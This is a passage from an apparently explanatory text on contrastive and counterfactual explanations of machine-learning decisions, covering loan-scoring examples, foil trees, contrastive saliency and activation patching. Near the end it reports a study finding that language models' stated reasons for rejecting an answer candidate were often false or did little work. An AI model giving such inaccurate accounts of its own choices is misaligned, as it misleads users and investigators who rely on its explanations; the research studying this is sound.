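The same kind of search works for any editable input, including a language model's prompt, but it is simplest with a short list of features like this one.

### Advice and explanation

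An applicant who asks "What would get me a loan?" wants to know what change would lead to approval, while one who asks "Why did the bank refuse rather than approve?" wants to know what made the difference. The answers often overlap. By Miller's definition, ⟨income 40, income 50⟩ and ⟨debt 50, debt 25⟩ are both contrastive causes of the refusal, and the applicant can also learn from each what to change.

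The answers differ when she compares herself with another applicant. Suppose the bank approved someone who also had an income of 40, but had a debt of 20 and scored 16. Only debt explains the different decisions. "Raise your income to 50" is still good advice, but it cannot explain why the bank treated them differently, because they earn the same.

The two kinds of explanation also differ when the data contain a mistake. Suppose the applicant really owes 25 and a clerk typed 50. The typing error explains why the bank refused rather than approved. If the bank tells her only that an income of 50 would have been enough, she learns something true but has no reason to suspect the error. A counterfactual about her debt would expose it. Wachter and colleagues regard checking data this way as an important use of their method, but it works only if the explanation mentions the wrong entry.

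Geibinger and colleagues show that the smallest change to a case can also differ from the shortest reasons for two outcomes. In their example, one classifier calls any bird with a pouch under its beak a pelican. Another calls a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird being classified is large and white, with a pouch and webbed feet. The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and shrink the bird. But the shortest description that guarantees a seagull is "no pouch, small, grey wing", so a comparison of reasons includes a grey wing, which this bird would not need because it already has a white body and webbed feet.

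### When the program chooses the foil

In the method of Wachter and colleagues, somebody chooses the desired output in advance. This is a *targeted* search, and the target is the foil. An *untargeted* search accepts any output other than the actual one. With only two possible outputs, the searches are the same. But suppose the bank sends applications that score between 12 and 15 to a loan officer. An untargeted search could stop at an income of 44, which would get the applicant a referral. The foil would then be referral, but she wanted to know about approval.

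Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, use an untargeted search in what they call the contrastive explanations method. It produces two lists:

- A *pertinent positive* is a minimal set of features in the input that would be enough, without the rest, to produce the same output.
- A *pertinent negative* is a minimal set of features missing from the input that would change the output if they were present.

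The terms come from medicine and criminology. A cough, a cold and a fever could mean flu or pneumonia, but a doctor will probably diagnose flu if the patient has no sputum or chills, which are the pertinent negatives.

To find a pertinent negative, the program looks for an addition δ to the input x that minimises:

c × max{ z(P) − max z(k), −κ } + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

Here z(P) is the score of the original output on the altered input, and max z(k) is the highest score of any other output. The first term falls as another output overtakes P, and stops falling once that output leads by κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit the number of features it involves. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress realistic inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds unrealistic inputs badly, so the last term penalizes them. For pertinent positives, the program searches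 the features already present for those that keep P ahead.

For a handwritten digit that a network classified as "3", the method highlighted the strokes that form a 3 and a short horizontal line that was missing from the top. With that line, the network would have classified the digit as "5". Nobody had asked about "5", but the method selected it because it was the easiest output to reach.

That can leave the user's question unanswered. Dhurandhar and colleagues also explained a network that rated a company's invoices as low, medium or high risk. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties, which would have raised the rating to high. This explains why the rating was medium rather than high, but it does not help an employee who expected a low rating understand why it was medium instead. Experts reviewed explanations for 45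 invoices and accepted about 95 per cent of the pertinent negatives. They judged whether the explanations suited the ratings, so the result does not show that the method answers questions about a particular foil.

We can easily target the search at a named output Q by replacing max z(k) with Q's score, so that the first term contains the logit difference z(P) − z(Q). Even then, pertinent negatives can only add features. In Miller's toy classifier, a fly becomes a bee if it gains a stinger and two wings, so a pertinent negative can explain "fly" rather than "bee". To explain "bee" rather than "fly", the method would have to remove those features, which it does not allow.

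### Features that can flip the output

Researchers who use formal logic to explain classifiers have another meaning for "contrastive explanation". *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines it as a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they are free to take other values. A clearer name is a *minimal flipping set*. For a model f, an input v and an output P, a set B is a flipping set if:

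some input x has x(i) = v(i) for every feature i outside B, and f(x) ≠ P

It is minimal if no smaller part of B would do. The definition is untargeted, though one can easily adapt it to a particular output. Its counterpart is a *sufficient set*, which guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. A set A is sufficient if:

every input x with x(i) = v(i) for every feature i in A has f(x) = P

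In the loan example, assume that incomes and debts range from 0 to 100. Changing either income or debt alone can flip the refusal, so {income} and {debt} are the minimal flipping sets. The only minimal sufficient set is {income, debt}, because if only one is fixed, changing the other can still lead to approval. But someone with an income of 20 and a debt of 50 would score only 10 even with no debt, which is too low for approval. Income is then the only minimal flipping set, and it is also sufficient by itself.

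The two kinds of set determine each other. A sufficient set must include at least one feature from every flipping set. Otherwise, every feature in some flipping set would be free to change, so the output could change. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the full result, known as minimal hitting-set duality. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one feature from every minimal flipping set, and the same holds with the two kinds of set swapped. A feature therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal flipping set.

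Listing all the minimal flipping sets cannot prove that a lender ignored an applicant's sex, even if sex is in none of them. Suppose the bank secretly adds 3 points for men. Changing the applicant's recorded sex would raise her score only from 10 to 13, which is not enough to flip the refusal. A change to income or debt alone can flip it, so no minimal flipping set includes sex. Yet she needs an income of 50 for approval, while a man with the same debt needs only 44. The sets correctly show that sex did not decide this refusal, but they don't reveal the higher standard she had to meet.

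A flipping set also does not include new values that would work. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) adds these values and a list of the features that must stay as they are. The other features can then vary freely without undoing the change. For the applicant, the explanation might be "income 50, if debt stays at 50". In tests on 21 datasets, the paper's program found an answer for all 3,755 predictions, with both tree-based models and small neural networks.

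Such guarantees are harder to obtain for larger models. The neural networks in those tests had two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 neurons. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of finding the smallest sufficient set, which can take exponentially many checks for neural networks in general. The researchers prove that the problem is just as hard for networks that add up separate components, even if each component combines only a small, fixed number of features. They found efficient methods for networks in which few of these combinations overlap.

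### Two words with several meanings

Recent papers use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" in conflicting ways. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), the counterfactual is the foil itself, so if a vehicle took road A, the counterfactual is that it did not. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) calls a minimal change to the input a contrastive explanation and uses "counterfactual" for the nearest training example with a different label, which is closer to a surrogate. Ignatiev and colleagues call a set of features that can flip the decision contrastive, and call it counterfactual once it includes the values and conditions that guarantee a change.

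*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses "contrastive" for the altered inputs that most of the field calls counterfactual, to avoid confusion with the term's use in the statistical study of causes. As *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) points out, researchers in causal inference usually use "counterfactual" to mean an outcome that did not occur, while those in explainable AI use it to mean the inputs that would have produced that outcome.

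From here on, a *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have changed the output, whatever its inventors call it. *Contrastive explanation* keeps its earlier meaning. A counterfactual explanation can answer "why P rather than Q?" if the change it names would have produced Q and corresponds to the difference the questioner is asking about. When the question is who was at fault, it can fail to answer in three ways.

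### Many equally near answers

The nearest input may not be unique. If the MAD is 10 for income and 25 for debt, raising the applicant's income by 10 and cutting her debt by 25 are both changes with a distance of 1. So is every mixture of the two, such as an income of 45 with a debt of 37.5. The bank could truthfully give any of these answers.

Ignatiev and colleagues measured how common such ties are. They counted two cases as equally near if both differed from the original in the same number of features, and tried to list all the nearest cases for each prediction of the tree-based models. The program ran out of time on 428 of the 3,755 predictions. For the rest, the median was 19 equally near cases and the maximum was 17,697.

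One response is to give several answers. Wachter and colleagues recommend this, and their program can produce different answers by starting from different random points. REASONX chooses a set of altered inputs that are close to the original but different from one another. DiCE can also return varied answers. In tests by Ignatiev and colleagues, it did well even when set to return just one, changing about two features on average, as their own method did. The 2017 method changed about 20 and found no valid answer in roughly one case in ten.

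A varied list of counterfactuals gives the applicant more options and makes it harder for the bank to hide an awkward one, but it does not show which feature the bank handled wrongly.

Even a unique answer may name a feature that does little to distinguish the two outcomes. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate this with a program that suggests outings. It recommends the mountains to someone who likes climbing if the weather is mild, and to someone who likes skiing if it is freezing. For the climber, "if it had been freezing, the answer would have been different" is a correct counterfactual, because the program would have suggested the cinema. But freezing weather doesn't distinguish the cinema from the mountains in general, since the program recommends the mountains to the skier when it is freezing.

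Amgoud and Cooper identify five types of counterfactual and show that nearly all existing methods produce the least demanding one, which guarantees only that one specific change to one specific input changes the outcome. A stronger type consists of features of the actual case that would change the outcome if they took any other value. "It is hot" explains a trip to the beach in this sense, because the program never suggests the beach in other weather. They also prove that no method can produce this stronger type for every decision. If it is freezing and the friend likes reading, the program suggests the cinema, and no feature or combination of features meets this condition.

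### Changes that nobody can make

Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The network had a known bias against black students. The data recorded race as 0 for white or 1 for black, but with a simple measure of distance the method produced counterfactuals with race values such as 0.3 and −1. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6. These problems disappeared when they also used the MAD-weighted distance.

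REASONX prevents impossible answers by letting users state constraints, for example that a person's birthplace cannot change or that age can only increase. If the applicant's income is held fixed, the answer becomes a rule: with an income of 40, any debt of 25 or less leads to approval. REASONX can also search for answers that satisfy two models at once. If the bank plans to raise the pass mark from 15 to 16, the applicant should aim for a debt of 20. REASONX works on decision trees, so any other kind of model must first be closely approximated by a tree.

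Constraints like these improve advice, but they can hide evidence of fault. Wachter and colleagues reported results for five students using the MAD-weighted distance. To reach an average predicted grade, the three white students needed only a different exam score, while the two black students needed a different exam score and a different race. Telling someone to change race is useless as advice, but the result shows that the network's predictions depended on race. Marking race as unchangeable would have hidden this, so an investigator should let the program vary race, sex and other fixed characteristics. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual that does not change race does not show that race was irrelevant.

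### Changes that are not causes in the world

A change that alters the model's output may not alter the outcome it predicts. Another of Wachter and colleagues' networks estimated women's risk of diabetes. It would have given one woman a score of 0.51 if her insulin reading had been 154.3. This describes the network's behavior but does not show that bringing her insulin to that level would change her chance of developing the disease.

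The method also assumes that each feature can change while the others stay the same. Suppose the applicant takes a better job in another town and has to borrow 10 to buy a car. Her income rises to 50, as the bank suggested, but her debt rises to 60. Her new score is 25 − 12 = 13, and the bank refuses again.

A causal model, which specifies how one feature affects another, can correct this. If every extra 1,000 of income brings 1,000 of new debt, the applicant's debt always equals her income plus 10. Her score is then 0.5 × income − 0.2 × (income + 10), and she needs an income of nearly 57 rather than 50. REASONX accepts such relationships as constraints if they are linear, but the user has to know them. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out because accurate ones are very hard to build. They argue that people checking their records for errors don't need one, since a typing error in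 one entry usually leaves the others unchanged.

That defence is sound when the question is why the bank's model refused the loan, because the model's decision depends on the recorded income and debt whether or not either affects anyone's ability to repay. The but-for test concerns harm in the world, so applying it also requires working out what would have followed from a different output. In the handcart crash, the label "pedestrian" would have saved the man only if the car had then braked in time.

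Searching for a different input has another limitation in such a case. Wachter and colleagues note that the same techniques can produce adversarial examples, in which changes too small for people to see make an image classifier choose a different label. A few altered pixels might have turned "trailer" into "pedestrian", but nobody had a duty to give the car a slightly different picture, so finding those pixels would not show what the supplier did wrong. The useful comparison keeps the picture and changes the software, for instance by training it on more people with carts. Similarly, if a fair model would have multiplied the loan applicant's debt by 0.1 instead of 0.2, she would have scored 15 under it and received the loan. A search for changes to her income or debt would miss this because it keeps the model fixed.

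## Methods that explain one prediction against a named foil

Several methods aim to identify which parts of one input led the model to the fact rather than to a foil the user has named. Some produce a short rule, such as "refused rather than approved because the debt is above 25". Others give contrastive scores to words or pixels, or work on the numbers inside the network.

### Foil trees

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests, and each path through the tests ends in a *leaf* that holds an answer. Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, use a small tree as a readable stand-in for the model. Their method has eight steps:

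1. Take the model's output as the fact.
2. Take the foil from the user's question, or use the model's second most likely output if the user gives none.
3. Collect or generate a set of cases and label each with the model's output.
4. Train a decision tree to separate the foil from all other outputs, giving more weight to cases that resemble the one in question.
5. Find the leaf where the case in question ends up.
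6. Find the nearest leaf labelled with the foil, counting the tests in between.
7. Discard the tests that both paths share, and merge any remaining ones that concern the same feature.
8. Present what is left as the explanation.

Consider again the loan applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 50. Suppose the program fits this tree for the foil "approved":

- If the debt is above 60, the answer is "not approved".
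- Otherwise, if the income is above 48, the answer is "approved".
- Otherwise, the answer is "approved" if the debt is at most 27, and "not approved" if it is higher.

The applicant ends up in the last "not approved" leaf. The nearest "approved" leaf differs only in the final test, so the explanation for her being refused rather than approved is that her debt is above 27. But with a debt of 27 she would score 20 − 5.4 = 14.6, and the bank would still refuse her. The rule is true of the tree, which only approximates the bank's model.

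Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on three small datasets, about irises, diabetes and heart disease, with four types of model. The trees' agreement with the models averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The explanations averaged 1.33 tests, although the datasets had 4 to 13 features. For three of the models on the diabetes data, the average was below one because the trees sometimes yielded no difference.

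The nearest foil leaf may cover very few cases or classify them badly. Robeer's *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)* (2018), the software package that accompanies the method, therefore also lets the user choose the leaf with the most foil cases or the most informative leaf. Each choice can give a different reason for the same decision. Asking "why B rather than A?" instead of "why A rather than B?" can also change the reason, because the method then trains the tree to recognise A instead of B.

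Even a short rule can mislead if its direction is wrong. The paper's sample dialogue contains this mistake. In it, a flower classified as *Iris setosa* would need narrower petals, at most 0.8 cm wide, to count as *Iris versicolor*. Setosa actually has the narrower petals, but a user who knew nothing about irises could not have spotted the error. The direction is correct in the example from Robeer's package, where the model chose setosa rather than versicolor partly because the petals were no more than 0.868 cm wide.

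### Subtracting the foil's scores

Foil trees suit data with a few named columns better than they suit text. For language models, Yin and Neubig adapted three existing scores by replacing the output for the fact with the difference between the outputs for the fact and the foil. Let q(P) and q(Q) be those outputs, such as logits, and let x(i) be the list of numbers that represents word i. The contrastive scores are:

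- **Gradient norm:** ‖∇[q(P) − q(Q)]‖₁
- **Gradient times input:** x(i) · ∇[q(P) − q(Q)]
- **Erasure:** [q(P) − q(Q)] with the full input, minus [q(P) − q(Q)] with word i blanked out

The gradients are with respect to x(i). Erasure measures the effect of a word directly, but requires running the model again for each word.

In the earlier example, where GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", naming a foil changes which word in the prompt scores highest. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" scores highest, because barking is more typical of dogs than crying is. With "walking" as the foil, "stop" does, which Yin and Neubig attribute to the negative connotations of barking.

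The researchers tested the scores on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two now very old models with 1.5 and 2.7 billion parameters. The first test used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". The researchers wrote rules to pick out the deciding word in 12 sets of such sentences and checked whether the explanations ranked it highly. Contrastive scores generally did better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. With most methods, the advantage was larger when the deciding word was further from the predicted one.

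This test assumes that the model relies on the same word a grammarian would. If it predicted "themselves" some other way, a faithful explanation would fail the test.

In the second test, ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. They made 4,000 judgements in all. The model was right in half the cases, so participants could not succeed just by choosing the correct word. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses and how often participants called the explanation useful.

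| Explanation shown | All cases | Model was right | Model was wrong | Called useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Adding the foil raised accuracy by only about 1.6 percentage points for gradient times input and 1.5 for erasure. If each accuracy figure is based on 800 judgements, those gains amount to 13 and 12 more correct guesses. Yin and Neubig report that the gains are statistically significant in an analysis that allows for differences between participants and word pairs. Without that adjustment, the standard error of each difference would be about 2.4 points, larger than either gain.

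Participants with contrastive explanations did barely better than a coin toss when the model was wrong, which is when an investigator would most need help. Participants called contrastive erasure useful far more often than ordinary erasure, although it hardly improved their guesses.

Yin and Neubig also used foils to study how GPT-2 makes certain distinctions. They computed explanations for one predicted word against thousands of foils, then grouped the foils for which the model drew on similar parts of the text. For the word "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". The explanations showed that GPT-2 often used names such as "Veronica" to choose a pronoun's gender. When it chose the wrong gender, the cause was often a gender-neutral name or a word of the opposite gender earlier in the text.

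Researchers still use the logit difference to investigate errors. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a plausible alternative.

### Heatmaps with a foil

Ordinary explanations of image classifiers have a similar problem. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, used LRP on photographs that contained both zebras and elephants. The heatmaps for "zebra" and "elephant" were almost identical, and each highlighted both animals. The researchers attribute this to the way LRP passes scores back through the network. Only neurons that the photograph activated can receive a share of the score, and those neurons are the same for every label.

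Their remedy, *contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation*, computes a second heatmap for "not zebra" and subtracts it:

R(contrastive) = max(0, R(P) − R(not P))

For the second heatmap, the program divides the fact's logit equally among all the other labels and passes these shares back through the network. Another version instead reverses the signs of the final weights for the fact.

We can try the first version on the bird classifier from earlier, using a common LRP rule that ignores negative weights. "Crow" has a logit of 6, so "magpie" and "emu" receive 3 points each.

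| Heatmap | Feathers | Black plumage | Small body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Not crow | 4.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Difference, with negative values set to zero | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The explanation correctly leaves out feathers. But a user who asks "why crow rather than emu?" needs to know about body size, which ranks a distant second to plumage. The published method has only one foil, "not crow". An engineer could make "emu" the foil by giving it all 6 points, which would leave scores of 0, 0 and 1.

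Dividing the points equally can also give credit to the wrong input. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example of this in a small network, where the deductions for the other labels cancel the right input's score.

In one test, Gu and colleagues covered the spot each method scored highest with a small patch of average colours and measured how far the score of the true label fell. On the VGG16 network, the average fall was 0.371 for ordinary LRP, and 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation, which is not contrastive, did better than all three, at 0.448. But the test is a poor measure of contrast, because covering a zebra's head would lower the score for "zebra" even if the head counted just as much towards "horse".

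Wang and Wang's class-contrastive backpropagation subtracts the explanations for other labels too. Eriksson and colleagues reproduced three versions, which subtract the average over all other labels, the explanation for the runner-up alone, or the blend weighted by probability described earlier. Only the runner-up version uses a single foil:

score = ∇z(P) − ∇z(Q), where Q is the label with the second-highest logit

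Replacing the runner-up with any label the user names is a trivial change. Subtracting the average made almost no difference to the heatmaps.

The reproduction largely confirmed the original results, although the team had to correct an equation and found that the original experiment had changed the pixels by up to three times the stated limit. In one test, they kept the parts of each bird photograph that supported the second most likely label and blurred the rest. Before blurring, that label had on average 29 per cent of the top two labels' combined probability. Its share rose to 46 per cent when ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps were used to select the parts, and to 76 per cent with the weighted contrastive ones. Eriksson and colleagues point out that such results are to be expected, since the test measures probability, which is what the contrastive method explains.

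In all these photographs, the top two labels had similar probabilities. When the runner-up had a probability below 10 per cent, both methods found nearly the same parts counting in favour of the top label. The reproduction suggests that this happens because the remaining weight is spread over many labels whose explanations cancel out, and because the explanation for a dominant label tends to be three or four times as strong as the others.

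*CASE* (2025) subtracts what a label has in common with the labels a network often confuses it with. Its heatmaps varied more between labels than those of competing methods, but in most settings they were no more faithful. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes a more direct test for questions such as "Why sports car and not convertible?" The test removes the highlighted regions and measures how much they mattered to the choice between the two labels. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) explains mistakes by replacing parts of the image's features. When a network mistook a cactus wren for a roadrunner, the method showed that the bird's head had favoured "roadrunner" and that its feet were the key to "cactus wren".

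### Working inside the network

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, look for the contrast in the network's internal representation of the input. Just before its last step, a text classifier has turned the text into a list of numbers, h. It then multiplies h by a separate list of weights for each label to get the logits. Subtracting the foil's weights from those of the fact gives a direction, u:

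u = w(P) − w(Q)

z(P) − z(Q) = u · h

Anything in h at right angles to u supports both labels equally. Projecting h onto u removes it and leaves the logit difference unchanged:

C(h) = u × (u · h) / (u · u)

In the bird classifier, h is (1, 1, 1) for feathers, black plumage and small body. For "crow" rather than "magpie", u is (0, 2, 0) and the projection of h onto u is (0, 1, 0), so only black plumage remains.

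In a real network, the numbers in h have no such names. To find out whether a concept such as gender affected a choice, the researchers train a simple linear classifier to detect it in h, remove the direction that classifier uses, and repeat until no linear classifier can detect the concept. They then measure how much the fact's share of the two probabilities has fallen:

δ = p(P) / [p(P) + p(Q)] before the change − p(P) / [p(P) + p(Q)] after it

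This share depends only on the logit difference, so the other labels have no effect on it. For example, removing the black plumage reduces the share of "crow" against "magpie" from 0.88 to 0.5, so δ is 0.38.

One experiment used a model that judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Such models tend to answer "follows" when all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Removing this overlap from h had a large effect on the choice between "follows" and "neither" (0.433) but almost none on the choice between "follows" and "contradicts" (0.006), a difference that a single importance score for overlap would not show.

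Another model guessed people's professions from short biographies. Gender had by far the largest effect (0.804) on its choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney". In the data, 9 per cent of the paralegals and 62 per cent of the attorneys were men. The model seems to have used gender to distinguish otherwise similar jobs, which is useful evidence for anyone investigating discrimination.

The size of the effect is less certain. When Jacovi and colleagues instead masked the names and pronouns in the biographies, the figure for the same pair was only about 0.105. Other words can still reveal a person's gender, but removing directions from h may also destroy other information. The method removes only what a linear classifier can detect in the last layer, so a result of zero would not prove that the model ignored gender.

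### When adding a foil changes little

Eberle and colleagues tested whether contrastive explanations differ from ordinary ones in practice. They used nine models (three sizes each of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) and four sets of texts. With two possible labels, the two kinds of explanation agreed almost perfectly. The table shows the correlations for tasks with more labels. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations rank the words identically.

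| Model | Five medical occupations | Eight classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

The team also asked people to mark the words in 100 biographies that showed why someone was, for example, a surgeon, or why they were a surgeon rather than a physician. People marked about eight words for the plain question and four for the contrastive one. For one surgeon, they marked "medical degree" only when there was no foil, which makes sense because physicians have medical degrees too. But the words people chose for the two questions overlapped about as much as the words different people chose for the same question. The models' contrastive explanations also matched people's choices no better than the ordinary ones did.

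Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default. This is a fair challenge to the claim that every why-question has an implicit foil, but not a refutation. Someone explaining why a person is a surgeon may have "not a surgeon" or the general public in mind. Naming a physician as the foil would then narrow the question, so the fall from eight words to four would be expected.

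For models, the result shows that adding a foil may be unnecessary when there are few labels and each has its own vocabulary. A dentist's biography usually contains words such as "dental", which favour "dentist" over any alternative. RoBERTa's explanations with and without a foil were also more alike when the model was more certain, much as Eriksson and colleagues found with images.

Despite this result, the foil may still matter for systems with many similar outputs. T5, which writes its answer as text instead of choosing from a short list of labels, had the lowest correlations on the medical biographies, and Eberle and colleagues expect contrast to be more useful for models that generate text. The top-ranked word can also change even when the correlation is high. In one nurse's biography, RoBERTa's highest-scoring word was "worked" without a foil but "abortion" when the foil was another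 occupation. Agreement between two explanations, or with human choices, also does not establish that either explanation is faithful to the model.

### Probabilities can hide the contrast

*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on speech translation, found a technical reason why some contrastive explanations hardly differ from ordinary ones. A model translating "I was curious" into Italian must choose between the feminine "curiosa" and the masculine "curioso". The researchers masked parts of recordings to find out what drove such choices. They compared two measures of the effect, the change in the difference between the two words' probabilities and the change in the fact's share of their sum. The second is Jacovi and colleagues' measure.

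Some invented numbers show how the two scores can disagree. The fact is "curiosa" and the foil is "curioso".

| Part masked | Probability of "curiosa" | Probability of "curioso" | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.001 | – | – |
| The word "curious" | 0.45 | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0 |
| A cue to the speaker's gender | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Masking the word "curious" halves the probability of both "curiosa" and the foil, "curioso", so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Yet it gets the highest difference score, because the foil's probability is too small to matter in the subtraction. The relative score correctly identifies the gender cue. Subtracting logits instead of probabilities would also work, because "curiosa" remains 900 times as likely as "curioso" when "curious" is masked, but only 8 times as likely when the gender cue is masked.

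For English-to-French translations, heatmaps based on the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with the ordinary ones, compared with 0.33 for the relative score. When the researchers used the difference score to choose which 2 per cent of a recording to mask, the model produced either form of the word in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. When they used the relative score, the model still produced one of the two forms in more than 30 per cent of cases with 20 per cent of the recording masked.

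In cases where one of the two forms still appeared, masking the top 5 per cent turned more than 70 per cent of feminine words masculine, but only about 30 per cent of masculine words feminine. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model uses the masculine by default. If so, it may choose the masculine rather than the feminine because the recording lacks a cue to a female voice, and masking cannot remove a missing cue.

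In a follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) used the relative score to learn which cues mattered. Masking between 1 and 20 per cent of each recording flipped the gender in 37 to 47 per cent of examples, depending on the language and model, and the researchers analysed only those examples. The more accurate model relied on words such as "I" to connect the gendered word to the speaker. It also used a wide range of frequencies in the voice rather than mainly pitch, contrary to earlier researchers' assumptions. Masking confirmed that the highlighted sounds affected the output, so this is stronger evidence than a heatmap alone, but it covers fewer than half of the examples.

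### Asking the model why it rejected the foil

A user can also ask a language model why it rejected an alternative. The reply may be fluent and specific without describing what drove the choice. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such replies by supplying whatever they described as missing.

In one example, a model had to compare the dates on which two film directors died, choosing its answer from six films with short profiles. Its explanation for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, and the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice. The added date was false, which did not matter because the test was whether the missing information had affected the choice.

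The results were mixed. In a run with three models and 387 questions, cases in which only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate were about 3.6 times as common as cases in which only the irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or with the original three when they had six candidates instead of four. The strongest result, which did not involve the stated reason, was that with six candidates, an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned.

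Many of the stated reasons were also false. In a pilot study, about 32 per cent of the specific reasons were based on the absence of something that was in the profile.

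## Explaining whole answers and actions

The methods described so far explain one choice from a fixed list, such as a label or the next token. But people often ask about whole answers or actions, such as why a chatbot refused a request rather than answering it, or why an agent (a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions) booked one flight rather than another. A reply of 300 tokens involves 300 choices, most of which don't matter to the person asking.

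The foil is now a sequence as well. A language model's probability for a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. To compare reply A with reply B, we can take logarithms and subtract:

log p(A) − log p(B) = Σ log p(a(t) | earlier tokens of A) − Σ log p(b(t) | earlier tokens of B)

The log-probability terms of the two replies cancel as long as the replies are identical. At the first token where they differ, the difference between the terms is exactly the logit difference between the two tokens. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so no later logit difference compares the replies directly.

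Many wordings can also count as the same act. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Here" 40 per cent of the time and then always helps. It begins with "Sorry" 35 per cent of the time and "Unfortunately" 25 per cent of the time, and after either word it always refuses. The most likely first token leads to help, yet the model refuses 60 per cent of the time. A user who asks why it refused doesn't care why it wrote "Sorry" rather than "Unfortunately", so the explanation should address the total probability of all the replies that refuse. Nobody can list them all, but an engineer can estimate the total by running the prompt a few hundred times and sorting the results.

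Someone must also find the step that made the difference. Suppose an agent misreads a date, searches for flights on Tuesday instead of Thursday, picks the cheapest and pays for it. We could say it paid for the Tuesday flight rather than a Thursday one because it had already selected the Tuesday flight. That is true but useless, because every step after the misreading was reasonable given the one before. Lavelle and colleagues had the same problem with Clover's sour milk, where somebody had to decide where the imagined history should branch off from the real one.

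### Copying activations between two runs

Researchers who study the internal workings of language models already ask contrastive questions, though usually about a single token. One of their main experiments is *activation patching*. An activation is a number that the network computes on the way to its output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome":

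1. Choose a similar prompt that leads to a different output, such as "The Louvre is in", which leads to "Paris".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations of one component with the saved ones.
4. See how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change.
5. Repeat this for every component of interest.

Some invented numbers show how to read the result. Say that the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If overwriting one component brings the difference down from 4 to −2, its effect is:

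(4 − (−2)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

Overwriting this component alone produces three-quarters of the shift from one prompt to the other. If overwriting a second component only lowers the difference to 3.8, its effect is 0.025, and the engineer can probably ignore it.

The answer has the double form that Gijsbers asked for, "P rather than Q, because C rather than D". The model output "Rome" rather than "Paris" because the component had its activations from the Colosseum run rather than the Louvre run. The Louvre run really happened, so it is a surrogate, whereas "Paris" is a foil. The result comes from an experiment on the model, so it is stronger evidence of a cause than an attribution score is.

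The second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Using the Italian for "The Colosseum is in" as the second prompt would locate the components that track the prompt's language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would locate those that determine which fact about the building the model retrieves. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any that register that the person is a political leader because, like the crow's beak, they contribute to the output in the same way in both cases.

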